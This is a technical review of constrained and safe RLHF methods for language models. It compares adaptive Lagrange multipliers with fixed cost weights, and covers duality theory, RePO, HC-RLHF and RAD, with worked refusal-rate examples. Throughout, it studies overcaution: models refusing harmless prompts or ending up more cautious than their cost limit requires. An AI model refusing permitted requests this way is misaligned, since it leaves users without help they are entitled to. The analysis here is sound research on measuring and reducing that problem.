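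GPT-4 judged the seven-weight comparison, according to the preprint by Dai and colleagues. Under the harmlessness instructions that the team published for GPT-4, a reply scores higher when it "follows the user's instructions and provides harmless information", and a reply that is already safe should try to offer more helpful information. If GPT-4 had the same instructions here, the harmlessness score partly measured helpfulness, and a model that gave bare refusals could lose on both measures. GPT-4's estimate of Beaver-v3's gain in helpfulness was also 119 Elo points lower than the human estimate, a gap large enough to matter when the methods under comparison are close.

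Dai and colleagues did not count refusals of harmless prompts. They built their evaluation set from prompts written for 14 harm categories, prompts from open-source datasets, and attacks on earlier models. A model that correctly refuses a harmful prompt can score lower on helpfulness, so a lower score isn't by itself evidence of over-refusal. The experiment provides evidence about overall helpfulness on this evaluation set, but it doesn't show that an adaptive multiplier reduces refusals of harmless prompts.

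### Later comparisons

Ji, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Safe RLHF-V*, extended the method to models that take images as well as text. Several of them also worked on Safe RLHF, so this is not an independent replication. They trained Qwen2-VL-7B with several starting values of the multiplier, either holding it constant or letting it adapt. With a constant multiplier, helpfulness and safety varied sharply with the value, and extreme values produced gibberish. With an adaptive multiplier, the trained model beat the original about 70% of the time on both helpfulness and safety, whatever the starting value.

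This is good evidence that adaptation makes a training run easier to set up, but weaker evidence that it gives a better trade-off, because a fixed run uses its starting value as the weight throughout, so changing that value should change the result. The corresponding setting in an adaptive run is the cost limit. A fair comparison would have to vary the cost limit in the adaptive runs and the weight in the fixed runs, then check which method gave more helpfulness at the same level of harm.

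Adaptation also brought new settings to tune. Ji and colleagues found that ordinary multiplier updates could make the model collapse, so they capped λ. More generally, according to OmniSafe's documentation, a large starting value or learning rate for the multiplier can leave reward low, while small ones can let the model exceed its cost limit. The stability that Ji and colleagues saw may therefore depend on their cap and learning rate.

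In the reported training run, the multiplier λ rose quickly to its cap and stayed there while the model learned to avoid unsafe replies. It then oscillated, with cost close to the limit, and finally declined to zero as reward and cost levelled off.

A final value of zero is surprising because, in theory, λ settles at zero only if a model trained for reward alone would also meet the limit. When Ji and colleagues trained Qwen2-VL-7B for helpfulness alone, it beat the original model on safety only 43.7% of the time on VLSBench, a safety benchmark for models that take images. Safe RLHF-V reached 60.5%, with almost the same helpfulness (85.0% against 85.9%). If the limit lay between those two levels of safety, the multiplier had not settled. The model would have stayed safe at the end because of what it had learned earlier, and further training with λ at zero could have let cost rise again.

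Over-caution is hard to see in these results too, because the judging can count an evasive answer as a gain in helpfulness. GPT-4o, which compared the replies, was told to ignore safety when rating helpfulness and to give bare refusals the lowest helpfulness score. In one published example, a user asked how to get past the security measures shown in a picture. The original model mentioned phishing and malware, while the trained model gave advice on strong passwords and software updates. GPT-4o judged the trained model's reply more helpful, though it noted that the reply did not directly address the question.

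Du and colleagues (2025) compared fixed weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4 with an adaptive version of their own method, starting from the same kind of Alpaca model as Safe RLHF. The adaptive version trained the finished weight-2 model for less than another hour, and its scores were much better afterward. However, it had extra training and a separate cost model, which the fixed-weight versions lacked. Another hour of training with the same cost model and the weight held at 2 would have been a fairer baseline.

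### Separating adaptation from a well-chosen weight

An adaptive run may do well because changing λ during training helps the model learn, or because the run finds a good value for λ. To distinguish these explanations, a developer could take the final value of λ from an adaptive run and retrain from the same reference model with λ fixed at that value. The two runs would need the same prompts, reward and cost models, number of steps, KL penalty and division by 1 + λ.

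If the fixed run did equally well, adaptation would be only a convenient way to find the weight. Under the equivalence argument, this is the expected result when both runs converge. If the adaptive run was still more helpful at the same measured harm, and this held across several seeds, the changes in λ would themselves have helped. Counting refusals of plainly harmless prompts in both runs would also show whether adaptation reduces over-caution, as it is supposed to.

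Fixing λ at its final value is a fair control only if λ has settled. After a run like the one in Safe RLHF-V, the control would fix λ at zero and train for reward alone. The adaptive run would then look safer just because the control ignored cost. In that case, the developer could use the average λ from late in training, or try a few values around it. Another run could replay the adaptive run's recorded λ values, whatever the new model's cost. If it did as well as the adaptive run, moving from a high weight to a low one would be enough, without feedback from the model's cost.

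Pandit and colleagues' objective offers another way to test whether an adaptive multiplier helps because it eases off once the model is safe. They keep the weight fixed but apply it only to the amount by which average cost exceeds the limit, so the cost gradient has full weight while the model is over the limit and disappears as soon as the model meets it. If so, this simpler method should also provide the benefit, without a learned multiplier.

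In work outside language models, Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that automatic multiplier updates are common but evidence for them is limited. In their experiments, automatic updates could match the best fixed multiplier and sometimes beat it, which they attribute to the different path that learning takes. The order in which training applies different multiplier values can therefore matter, although their tasks were very different from training a chat assistant.

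Running the control for Safe RLHF would take fairly little time and money. One round of training took Dai and colleagues 10 to 20 hours on a server with eight GPUs, and they released their data and code, including the fixed-weight baseline. The control could reuse the existing preference labels, which cost the project about $70,000.

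## The case that constraints and fixed weights reach the same frontier

By strong duality, a result in optimisation, the most helpful model within a cost limit is also the best model for some fixed weight on cost, λ. A run with λ fixed at the value where an adaptive run settled should therefore produce the same model, and so refuse the same harmless requests.

### Mixing two models

The argument starts by combining any two models, A and B, into a third that tosses a fair coin for each prompt, replying as A would on heads and as B would on tails. The third model's average reward and average cost are each exactly halfway between those of A and B, because both averages are linear in the policy. A policy is the set of probabilities that a model gives to its possible replies.

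KL divergence is convex rather than linear, so the mixture's divergence from the reference model is at most the average of the other two, and usually less. In the worked example, the reference model refuses 5% of prompts. If A is the reference model itself, with a divergence of 0, and B refuses 65% of prompts, with a divergence of 1.32, then the mixture refuses 35% and has a divergence of 0.43, well below the average of 0.66.

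Net reward is average reward minus β times the divergence. The mixture's cost is halfway between the costs of A and B, and its net reward is at least halfway between theirs. If every possible model is plotted with cost along the bottom and net reward up the side, the frontier can't dip below the straight line between two models on it, because a mixture of them would lie above the dip.

If a curve has no dents, you can draw a straight line through any point on it so that the whole curve lies on or below the line. Suppose the line passes through the best model for a cost limit of −5 and has slope λ. The fixed-weight objective, net reward minus λ times cost, is the same everywhere on the line and lower everywhere below it, so no model can score higher on that objective than this one.

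The argument fails if the ruler has to be vertical, because the weight would then be infinite. Huang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming Slater's condition, which requires that some model's cost be strictly below the limit. The worked example breaks this condition at a limit of −8, which only a model that refuses everything can meet. With a KL penalty, every finite weight leaves a small probability of an answer, so no finite weight brings the cost down to −8. Any looser limit has a matching finite weight.

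### Finding the weight that matches a limit

To find that weight, we can score each model by its net reward, plus a bonus of λ for every point its average cost is below the limit τ, or minus a penalty of λ for every point above. A model that meets the limit gets no penalty, so its score is at least its net reward. The highest score any model can reach is therefore an upper bound on the net reward of every model that meets the limit. By strong duality, the lowest such bound over all weights equals the net reward of the best model that meets the limit, and λ* is the weight that gives this bound.

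The dual function gives the height of the ceiling for each weight. Huang and colleagues derived an explicit formula for it by substituting the closed-form best policy into the objective. They require the model to be safer than the reference model by a set margin; for a plain cost limit, the formula becomes

$$D(\lambda)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)}\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)-\lambda\,(c(x,y)-\tau)}{\beta}\right)\right]$$

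The inner average covers the reference model's replies to one prompt, and the outer average covers prompts. For the worked example, with β = 1 and a limit of −5, it gives these values:

| Weight λ | Ceiling D(λ) | Average cost of the best model for that weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.95 | −0.41 |
| 0.5 | 1.81 | −1.93 |
| 1 | 1.02 | −4.54 |
| 1.07 | 1.01 | −5.00 |
| 1.5 | 1.60 | −7.46 |
| 2 | 3.01 | −7.97 |

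The lowest ceiling is 1.01, at a weight of 1.07. The best permitted model has an average reward of 2.00 and a divergence of 0.99, so its net reward is also 1.01.

The table also shows where the multiplier rule comes from. *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) shows that the slope of the dual function is the limit minus the model's average cost. When cost is above the limit, the slope is negative, so raising λ moves towards the function's minimum; when cost is below the limit, lowering λ does. An adaptive run therefore searches for the same λ* that the formula gives, but it uses a partly trained model instead of the best model for each λ.

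Since the formula uses only the reference model's replies, a developer can estimate λ* before any training and then train once at that fixed weight. Huang and colleagues demonstrated this with 128 responses from a reproduction of Alpaca-7B for each of 1,000 prompts. The estimate becomes unreliable when the replies that matter are rare. If the reference model refused a prompt only once in 1,000 tries, 128 sampled replies would contain no refusal 88% of the time, and the estimate for that prompt would miss the reply that a strict limit favours. Du and colleagues also point out that the theoretical guarantee assumes the best policy under the learned cost model meets the limit, which is hard to verify.

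### What a limit still offers

Even if both methods reach the same frontier, a limit lets the developer choose a point on it in units of harm, at least as the cost model scores harm. The right weight is much harder to guess because it depends on the rest of the set-up. In the worked example, a limit of −5 corresponds to a weight of 1.07. With the same limit, the weight would be 0.81 if the reference model refused 20% of prompts instead of 5%, or 1.74 if a new reward model valued an answer at 8 points more than a refusal instead of 4.

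Real training runs show the same difficulty. Liu and colleagues trained models based on Llama-2-7B at two weights. A weight of 1 gave an average reward of 2.90 and an average cost of −9.47, while a weight of 0.4 gave 4.26 and −0.58. Both met the cost limit of 0, but the lower weight reduced helpfulness much less. The developers could not have predicted from the weight of 0.4 alone that the cost would end up just under zero.

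This advantage comes from setting a limit and doesn't require an adaptive multiplier. A developer can set a limit, calculate λ* and train with the weight fixed at that value. Trying several weights and keeping the one whose model comes closest to the limit also works, but it takes more training runs.

### Ties between models

By duality, the constrained solution is one of the best models at weight λ*. Other models may tie with it, and often do without a KL penalty. We count each answer in the worked example as 4 points of reward and each refusal as 0. The next table covers models that refuse every harmful prompt, and its last three columns give reward minus the weight times cost.

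| Harmless prompts refused | Average reward | Average cost | Score at weight 0.6 | Score at weight 2/3 | Score at weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | −3.2 | 5.12 | 5.33 | 5.44 |
| 37.5% | 2.0 | −5.0 | 5.00 | 5.33 | 5.50 |
| All | 0 | −8.0 | 4.80 | 5.33 | 5.60 |

The middle row is the best choice under a cost limit of −5, but no weight makes it the only best choice. With a weight below 2/3, the best model refuses no harmless prompts, and with a weight above 2/3, it refuses all of them. At exactly 2/3, all refusal rates score equally, so training could stop at any of them. They tie because this part of the frontier is a straight line on the chart, so a ruler with the same slope touches all of it at once.

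Szepesvári compared this problem to rock-paper-scissors in a blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). If Bob picks each move a third of the time, Alice can expect to break even whatever she plays. But if she settles on anything other than an even mix, Bob can change his strategy and win. So Alice can't work out her own best strategy just from knowing Bob's. Similarly, a developer can't work out which of the tied models meets the limit just from knowing λ*.

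Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023), in *ReLOAD*, called the mistake of overlooking these ties the "scalarization fallacy". Scalarization means combining several objectives into one number. Standard reinforcement learning problems always have a best policy that makes the same choice every time in a given situation, but a constrained problem may require randomness. In a small example from *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), the best policy takes one action exactly two-thirds of the time, while training on a fixed weight often produces a policy that always or never takes it. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs*, showed more generally that no reward function that stays the same over time can capture a class of goals that includes constrained problems.

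Wachi and colleagues extended the warning to language models, where the KL penalty largely removes the problem. The penalty depends on the model's own probabilities, so it bends the straight stretch of the frontier into a curve, and each fixed weight then corresponds to a single point. Huang and colleagues prove that the solution is unique as long as the cost model distinguishes between replies to the same prompt.

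How much the penalty helps in practice depends on its size. The following figures are for the worked example with a limit of −5:

| β | Weight that meets the limit | Width of the range of weights over which harmless refusals go from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 0.707 | 0.073 |
| 0.01 | 0.671 | 0.0073 |
| 0 | 0.667 | 0 |

The objection therefore fails in theory for any positive β, but it still describes what a coarse sweep would find when β is small.

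A developer could also get around a truly straight stretch of the frontier by training one model with a weight just below 2/3 and another with a weight just above it, then sending a random 37.5% of prompts to the second. The average cost would be −5, and the average reward would match that of the constrained solution, but few users would want chance to decide whether their request is refused.

Another way is to combine the objectives with a Tchebycheff score, which is the largest weighted shortfall of any objective from its ideal value. If the ideals in the worked example are a reward of 4 and a cost of −8, the model with 37.5% refusals falls short by 2 on reward and 3 on cost. With weights of 3 and 2, both weighted shortfalls are 6. Any other refusal rate on the straight stretch makes one of them larger, so only this model has the lowest score. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*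 (2026) uses a smoothed version of this score and shows that varying its weights recovers the whole frontier. It applies the score to trade-offs among policies that already meet their safety constraints, so the score doesn't replace the cost limit.

### What a network can learn

The coin-toss argument assumes that the mixture of two models is available. That is true if the developer can choose any policy, but training sets the parameters of one network, and there may be no setting that reproduces the mixture exactly. Liu and colleagues derive strong duality from the concavity of net reward. As Li and colleagues point out, net reward is no longer concave when the variables are a network's parameters.

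A dent in the frontier could make the constrained solution unreachable with any fixed weight. Suppose, still with no KL penalty, that a network can't learn to refuse 37.5% of harmless prompts without its other answers getting worse, so its reward at a cost of −5 is 1.8 instead of 2.0. If the only alternatives are refusing none of the harmless prompts or all of them, this is still the best model within a limit of −5. But it scores higher than the first alternative only at weights above 0.78, and higher than the second only at weights below 0.6, so it isn't the best model at any weight.

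An adaptive multiplier doesn't necessarily solve this problem, because each training step also optimizes a weighted sum. Once λ is high enough to move the model away from the first alternative, the second already scores higher, so training may swing between the two.

*Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) bounds the error that arises because a network can't imitate every policy exactly. The bounds depend on a quantity ν, which is smaller the more closely the network can imitate an arbitrary policy. The duality gap is at most proportional to ν, and the bound on the resulting errors in reward and in meeting the limit scales with √ν. A large model that can adjust its replies to each prompt almost independently should have a small ν. But the theory doesn't give a figure for any particular model, and developers have no easy way to measure ν. The earlier result that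 refusals spread between prompts through shared parameters is a reason not to assume that ν is negligible.

### Training that does not settle

Strong duality describes the best model for each weight, but a training run may not reach that model. Moskovitz and colleagues trained a simulated walking figure with an upper limit on its height. Learning looked smooth when averaged over several runs, but within a single run the figure alternated between walking normally, which broke the limit, and lying on the ground, which earned little reward. For a chat assistant, the equivalent would be alternating between answering too many harmful requests and refusing too many harmless ones.

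Safe RLHF may also have missed its target. If the cost limit of 0 was binding, Beaver-v1's cost should have settled there, but when Liu and colleagues tested the model on 2,000 prompts, its average cost was −11.64 and its average reward was only 0.39. The test prompts differed from the training prompts, which may explain part of the gap. But a model so far inside its limit could probably have been more helpful without exceeding it.

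This objection doesn't show that constrained training reaches better trade-offs, because oscillation can't move a model above the frontier. It applies mainly to adaptive multipliers, since a single run at a good estimate of λ* keeps the weight fixed. Recent work has tried to prove that adaptive runs also converge.

Du and colleagues proved in 2025 that their method's shortfall in net reward and its excess cost both shrink in proportion to 1/√K, where K is the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds halves that part of the error. Errors from estimating cost and from gaps in the preference data remain. The proof assumes Slater's condition, a known upper bound on λ*, and that training can reach any policy of the required form. It applies to a model drawn at random from all K rounds, not to the final model. Du and colleagues leave real networks to future work.

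In 2026, Li and colleagues proved that correcting each update with a predicted gradient makes the last model converge. If training can choose any policy, the bound on the distance from the solution shrinks by a constant factor with every update. A real network only gets within some distance of the solution, and that distance depends on errors in the updates.

Besides Slater's condition, the proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that the reference model gives every possible reply at least some minimum probability. Language models satisfy the last assumption, but the minimum is tiny. With a vocabulary of 32,000 word pieces, the least likely reply of 100 pieces has a probability below 10⁻⁴⁵⁰. The size of the neighbourhood also depends on this minimum, so the theorem is little help in predicting how close a real run will come.

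Li and colleagues also built a small test problem with two possible replies. The more rewarding reply may appear at most 30% of the time, and the reference model already gives it exactly 30% of the time, so the reference model is the best permitted model. Standard updates still did not converge to it, but the corrected updates did.

In their test on Alpaca-7B, the corrected method ended with higher reward and better safety than the standard one. They deliberately chose large step sizes to make the standard method unstable, including 0.5 for the multiplier, compared with at most 0.04 in Safe RLHF. The test therefore shows that the correction helps an unstable run, not that ordinary settings cause instability. As they describe it, they applied the correction only to the multiplier and trained the model with ordinary PPO, so the experiment doesn't fully match the method in the proof. Moskovitz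 and colleagues had already shown that correcting only one side isn't enough for some problems.

*Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, also from 2026, treats the multiplier λ as an adversary that makes the model's objective as bad as possible. It proves convergence at a rate of 1/√K to a stationary point, where small changes to the network no longer help but a better model may still exist. The proof requires the objective to curve as the adversary's variable changes. With a plain cost limit, the objective is linear in λ, so the theorem doesn't apply unless the developer adds a curved term.

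### Distance from the reference model as a third axis

The duality argument applies to net reward, which already includes the penalty for moving away from the reference model. Most comparisons between methods plot plain reward against cost. The full trade-off also includes KL divergence from the reference model, so a method can look better on reward and cost by diverging further.

In the worked example, each of the three models below is the best fixed-weight solution for its own value of β, and all three have an average cost of −3.2.

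| β | Weight λ | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.93 | 82% | 10% | 3.01 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 91% | 5% | 3.11 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | 3.20 | 0.64 |

The same fixed-weight method produced all three models, and the last one does better entirely because of a weaker KL penalty. It refuses fewer harmless prompts and answers fewer harmful ones than the other two. On a plot of reward against cost, it is directly above them, which makes it look as if the frontier moved outward.

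Some of the last model's apparent advantage may also disappear when people judge the replies, because a model that diverges more has more room to exploit errors in the learned scores.

Safe RLHF's KL penalty depends on λ, which complicates comparisons between adaptive and fixed-weight training. The theory in *Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* subtracts the KL penalty from reward, but the paper's plot of trained models shows only helpfulness and safety. To show that a constrained method reaches a better trade-off, an experiment would have to find higher reward at the same cost and KL divergence.

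## The case for stricter limits

Constrained training and fixed weights both control only the average cost of a model's replies. Some researchers consider that too weak where a single bad reply can do serious damage. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) give toxic replies and leaks of private data as examples in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*. They argue that a medical assistant may need almost no tolerance for harmful replies, while a general assistant can accept more risk. After a needless refusal, a user can usually rephrase the question or look elsewhere, but the damage from a dangerous answer may be permanent.

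A limit on average cost can fail in two ways. Some replies can be unsafe even when the average is within the limit, and the developer can misjudge the average because training uses only a sample of replies.

### How safe replies compensate for unsafe ones

*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "safety compensation" for safe replies that offset unsafe ones in the average cost. In its example, a model gives a safe reply to one prompt, with a cost of −10, and an unsafe reply to another, with a cost of +5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of 0.

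They warn that such a model can be too restrictive on some prompts and unsafe on others. Changing one number in the worked example shows how this can happen. Without a KL penalty, the model refused harmful prompts first, because refusing them became the better choice once λ passed 0.29, compared with 0.67 for harmless ones. If the reward model scores a detailed harmful answer 12 points above a refusal instead of 4, the threshold for harmful prompts rises to 0.86, and the model refuses harmless prompts first. At a limit of −5, the best model then refuses 96% of harmless prompts and answers every harmful one.

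Peng and colleagues looked for compensation in real training runs. They chose a set of prompts on which Alpaca-7B already met the average limit, although nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Safe RLHF brought little improvement, and about a third of the replies in each batch were still unsafe near the end of training.

### Penalising only unsafe replies

Their alternative, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), aims for a cost of zero or less on every reply. It replaces each cost with its positive part, max(c, 0), which is zero for any safe reply. The objective becomes

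$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-\lambda\max(c(x,y),0)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

In the two-prompt example, the positive parts are 0 and 5, so the average penalty is 2.5λ and the safe reply can't offset the unsafe one. Pandit and colleagues instead take the positive part of the average, which gives no penalty here. They reject a limit on every reply because they expect it to make training brittle.

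RePO's penalty could also reduce over-refusal. A harmless answer with a cost of −2 and a refusal with a cost of −8 both have a penalty of zero, so refusing does not lower the penalty. In the original worked example, with β = 1 and λ = 2, the ordinary penalty made the model refuse 99% of harmless prompts. Under RePO's penalty, it would refuse 0.1% of them and still refuse 99% of harmful ones.

This protection depends on the cost model scoring harmless answers at or below zero. Suppose it mistakenly gives the novelist's lock-picking answer a cost of +1. RePO's rule then forbids the answer, however helpful it is. With λ at 15, the highest value allowed in Peng and colleagues' Alpaca-7B run, the model in the example would refuse the question almost every time. A limit on average cost would let low costs elsewhere offset this one, so compensation can protect harmless answers that the cost model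 scores too high.

Unlike an ordinary multiplier, RePO's λ can never fall, because each update adds a multiple of the average positive cost, which is never below zero. For the same reason, no model can do better than exactly meet RePO's condition. This violates Slater's condition, which the equivalence between limits and fixed weights relied on. In the worked example, every finite λ leaves some small chance of a harmful answer.

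Peng and colleagues could not use the positive part directly in PPO, because PPO scores each reply relative to an average, and a reply with a below-average cost may still be unsafe. They used cost to split each batch into safe and unsafe replies. Safe replies contributed only a reward gradient, while unsafe replies contributed reward minus λ times cost, all divided by 1 + λ.

They compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, the stepwise method of Wachi and colleagues:

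| Starting model | Training | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Instruction tuning only | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
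| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

The first three columns of results come from the same reward and cost models used to train RePO, so they favour methods that exploit those models' errors. GPT-4o's ratings are a useful check, and they also put RePO well ahead of Safe RLHF on safety. But when GPT-4o compared responses directly on 100 prompts from the Safe RLHF test data, the RePO and Safe RLHF versions of Llama each won 42% of the time.

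Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the positive part alone, but other settings differed too. For Alpaca-7B, they used the released Beaver-v1 model as the baseline. Their own run used a KL coefficient of 0.05, half the base value in Safe RLHF, and a weaker KL penalty can improve both reward and cost. On Llama, the learning rate for RePO was 2.5 times that for Safe RLHF.

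None of the tests measured refusals of harmless prompts. Besides the Safe RLHF test data, the prompts covered physical dangers, hate speech, controversial topics and malicious instructions. The gain in helpfulness doesn't show that RePO refuses fewer harmless prompts either, because a longer refusal can score as more helpful. When a user asked for a baseball player's home address, the Safe RLHF model declined in one sentence, while the RePO model declined in about 160 words, with advice on following the player on social media and protecting one's own data. RePO's mechanism gives a good reason to expect fewer needless refusals, but these experiments don't show whether that happened.

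### An average far below the limit

The Safe RLHF model's average cost of −12.50 is far below its limit of 0, and close to the −11.64 that Liu and colleagues measured for the same model. By a rule called complementary slackness, which Chittepu and colleagues derive in their work on inference-time alignment, a constrained optimum can have slack only if its multiplier is zero:

$$\lambda^*\,\big(\mathbb{E}[c(x,y)]-\tau\big)=0$$

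With λ* at zero, the constrained optimum is the model with the highest net reward. The starting model is one of the candidates and has no KL penalty, so the optimum's average reward must be at least as high as the starting model's. The Safe RLHF model's average reward was 0.71 lower than the starting model's, so on these prompts it can't be the optimum for a limit of 0. The theory doesn't apply exactly, because the model was trained on different prompts and also learned to imitate Alpaca's answers. Still, training appears to have made the model more cautious than its limit required.

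That extra caution may not have affected harmless prompts. In the worked example, the model that refuses only harmful prompts has an average cost of −3.2, and on a test with only harmful prompts its average would be −8. It could use up its slack under a limit of 0 only by answering harmful requests, which no developer wants. RePO reached an even lower average cost, −13.85, although its penalty gives no credit for costs below zero. A very low average may therefore mean only that the cost model gives very low scores to refusals of harmful requests. Slack is a reason to test the model on harmless prompts, but it can't replace that test.

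On Llama, the training settings help explain the slack. Peng and colleagues kept λ between 1 and 80 for Safe RLHF, so it could never fall to zero after the model met the limit. In the worked example with β = 1, meeting a limit of 0 requires no weight on cost, but a minimum λ of 1 would bring average cost down to −4.54 and make the model refuse 28% of harmless prompts. RePO had the same minimum, but it affected only unsafe replies. Some of RePO's advantage on Llama may come from this setting.

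The results also weaken the case for simply lowering the limit on average cost. On Alpaca-7B, 9.42% of replies were unsafe even though the average cost was 12.5 points below the limit. The model would also have met a limit of −10. Reducing those unsafe replies requires a rule that applies to them directly.

### Adding a margin for statistical error

A model that meets its limit on a sample of replies may exceed it on the full range of prompts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* addresses this with a method called HC-RLHF, which trains against a deliberately pessimistic limit and then tests the result on prompts held back from training. During training, the model has to satisfy

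$$\hat{C}+K(\delta)\,\hat{S}\le\tau$$

where Ĉ is the average cost in the sample, Ŝ is the standard deviation of those costs and δ is the acceptable probability of returning a model that breaks the limit. The size of the margin depends on

$$K(\delta)=4\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,B-1}}{\sqrt{B}}+2\,\frac{t_{1-\delta,\,n_s-1}}{\sqrt{n_s}}$$

Here B is the number of replies in a training step and n_s is the number of held-out prompts. The t values are cutoffs from Student's t-distribution, about 1.3 when δ is 0.1 and about 2.4 when δ is 0.01. The researchers chose the factors 4 and 2 because these values balanced safety and helpfulness well in experiments.

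With 4,000 held-out prompts, as in the main experiments, the margin in standard deviations of cost is:

| Replies per training step | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.97 | 1.81 |
| 128 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.27 | 0.49 |

The experiments used δ = 0.1 and 32 replies on each of four GPUs, or 128 in total. Nearly all of the margin comes from this small training batch. Ten times as many held-out prompts would reduce the margin only from 0.50 to 0.47, while four times as many replies per step would reduce it to 0.27.

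After training, the safety test adds a much smaller margin, about 0.02 standard deviations, to the average cost on the held-out prompts. The training margin is larger because training evaluates many versions of the model on the same data, and one of them may look safe by luck. If the final model fails the test, the method returns "No Solution Found" and leaves the developer to decide what to do. The proof counts this outcome as safe, but it gives no assurance about the original model if the developer then deploys it.

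The margin's effect on refusals depends on where the limit is. In the worked example without a KL penalty, with a margin of 0.50 standard deviations and a limit of 0, a model that answers everything passes the ordinary test with an average cost of −0.4. Its costs have a standard deviation of 3.2, so it fails the pessimistic test. To pass, it has to refuse about 42% of harmful requests but needn't refuse any harmless ones, so the margin improves safety here without affecting users with harmless questions.

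At a limit of −3, the model that refuses only harmful prompts has an average cost of −3.2 and meets the ordinary limit. Under the pessimistic version, with the same margin, it must also refuse about 26% of harmless prompts. The share is this high because the extra refusals lower the average cost but also widen the spread of costs, which increases the margin.

The probability of returning a model above its limit is provably at most δ, assuming that sample averages follow a normal distribution and that users send the same mix of prompts after deployment as in training. The guarantee covers only the average learned cost. In the example above, the model that passes at a limit of 0 still answers more than half of all harmful requests.

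The meaning of the limit is also uncertain. The researchers trained their cost model only on rankings, without the safe and unsafe labels that Dai and colleagues had used to give zero a meaning. Keeping average cost below zero therefore does not by itself guarantee that replies are safe.

The researchers tested HC-RLHF on Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B. They trained Qwen2-1.5B 30 times on 1,000 examples with a limit of 0, and no run exceeded the limit. That fits the promised failure rate of at most 10%, although a true rate of 9.5% would produce no failures in 30 runs about 5% of the time. On Llama3.2-3B, they ran HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF once at each of five limits. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF met 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12.

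HC-RLHF did not appear to lose helpfulness. GPT-4o-mini compared replies to 100 test prompts and preferred HC-RLHF to Safe RLHF for helpfulness on both of the larger models:

| Model | HC-RLHF more helpful | Tie | Safe RLHF more helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% | 14% | 29% |

A stricter limit can't explain this gain. Every model that meets the pessimistic limit also meets the ordinary one, so the best model under the ordinary limit must have at least as much net reward as the best model under the pessimistic one. The difference probably comes from another part of training. HC-RLHF used a version of REINFORCE, a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm than PPO, which the original Safe RLHF used.

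In theory, adding a small margin to the cost limit lowers net reward by about λ times the margin's width. In the worked example with β = 1, tightening the limit from −3.2 to −5 lowers net reward by 1.6 points. The HC-RLHF experiments don't show how large the loss is in practice, because they include no runs that differ only in the margin and no separate test on harmless prompts.

*Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) requires every version of the model that runs during training to meet the harmlessness limits, including versions created only to explore, as well as the final model. This matters when people have to read and judge the replies of a half-trained model.

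### Limits on the whole distribution of costs

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues proposed a different replacement for the average in 2026. Their method, Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), compares the full range of a model's costs with those of the reference model. If each model's replies are sorted from lowest cost to highest and the new model's cost is no higher than the reference model's at every position, its costs are better in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance. The new model then has no more replies above any given cost threshold than the reference model does.

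Exact dominance is hard to train for, so RAD uses a looser condition:

$$\int_0^1 w(q)\,\big(Q_{\mathrm{ref}}(q)-Q_{\pi}(q)\big)_+\,dq\ \ge\ \kappa$$

Q(q) is the cost at position q in the sorted list, so 90% of replies have a cost below Q(0.9). The plus sign keeps only the positions where the new model improves, w sets how much each position counts, and κ is the required improvement.

This condition still allows a large improvement in one reply to make up for another reply getting worse. Suppose the reference model's two replies both cost 5 and the new model's cost −20 and 6. The improvements are 25 and 0, since an increase in cost counts as zero improvement. Their average of 12.5 satisfies a requirement of 10 even though the worst reply became worse. Chittepu and colleagues say that such reversals usually shrink towards zero by the end of training. With equal weights and no reversals, the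 condition limits only the average cost relative to the reference model's average, so making safe replies safer still helps satisfy it.

Putting all the weight on the worst tenth of replies changes that incentive. In the worked example, the reference model answers most harmful prompts, so every reply in its worst tenth has a cost of 6. If a model refuses only harmful prompts, its worst tenth consists of answers to harmless prompts, each with a cost of −2, an improvement of 8. Beyond that point, a slightly stricter limit can sharply increase over-refusal. If the developer requires an improvement of 8, the model doesn't need to refuse any harmless prompts. If the developer requires 10, the average cost of the worst tenth must fall to −4, and the model has to refuse 92% of harmless prompts.

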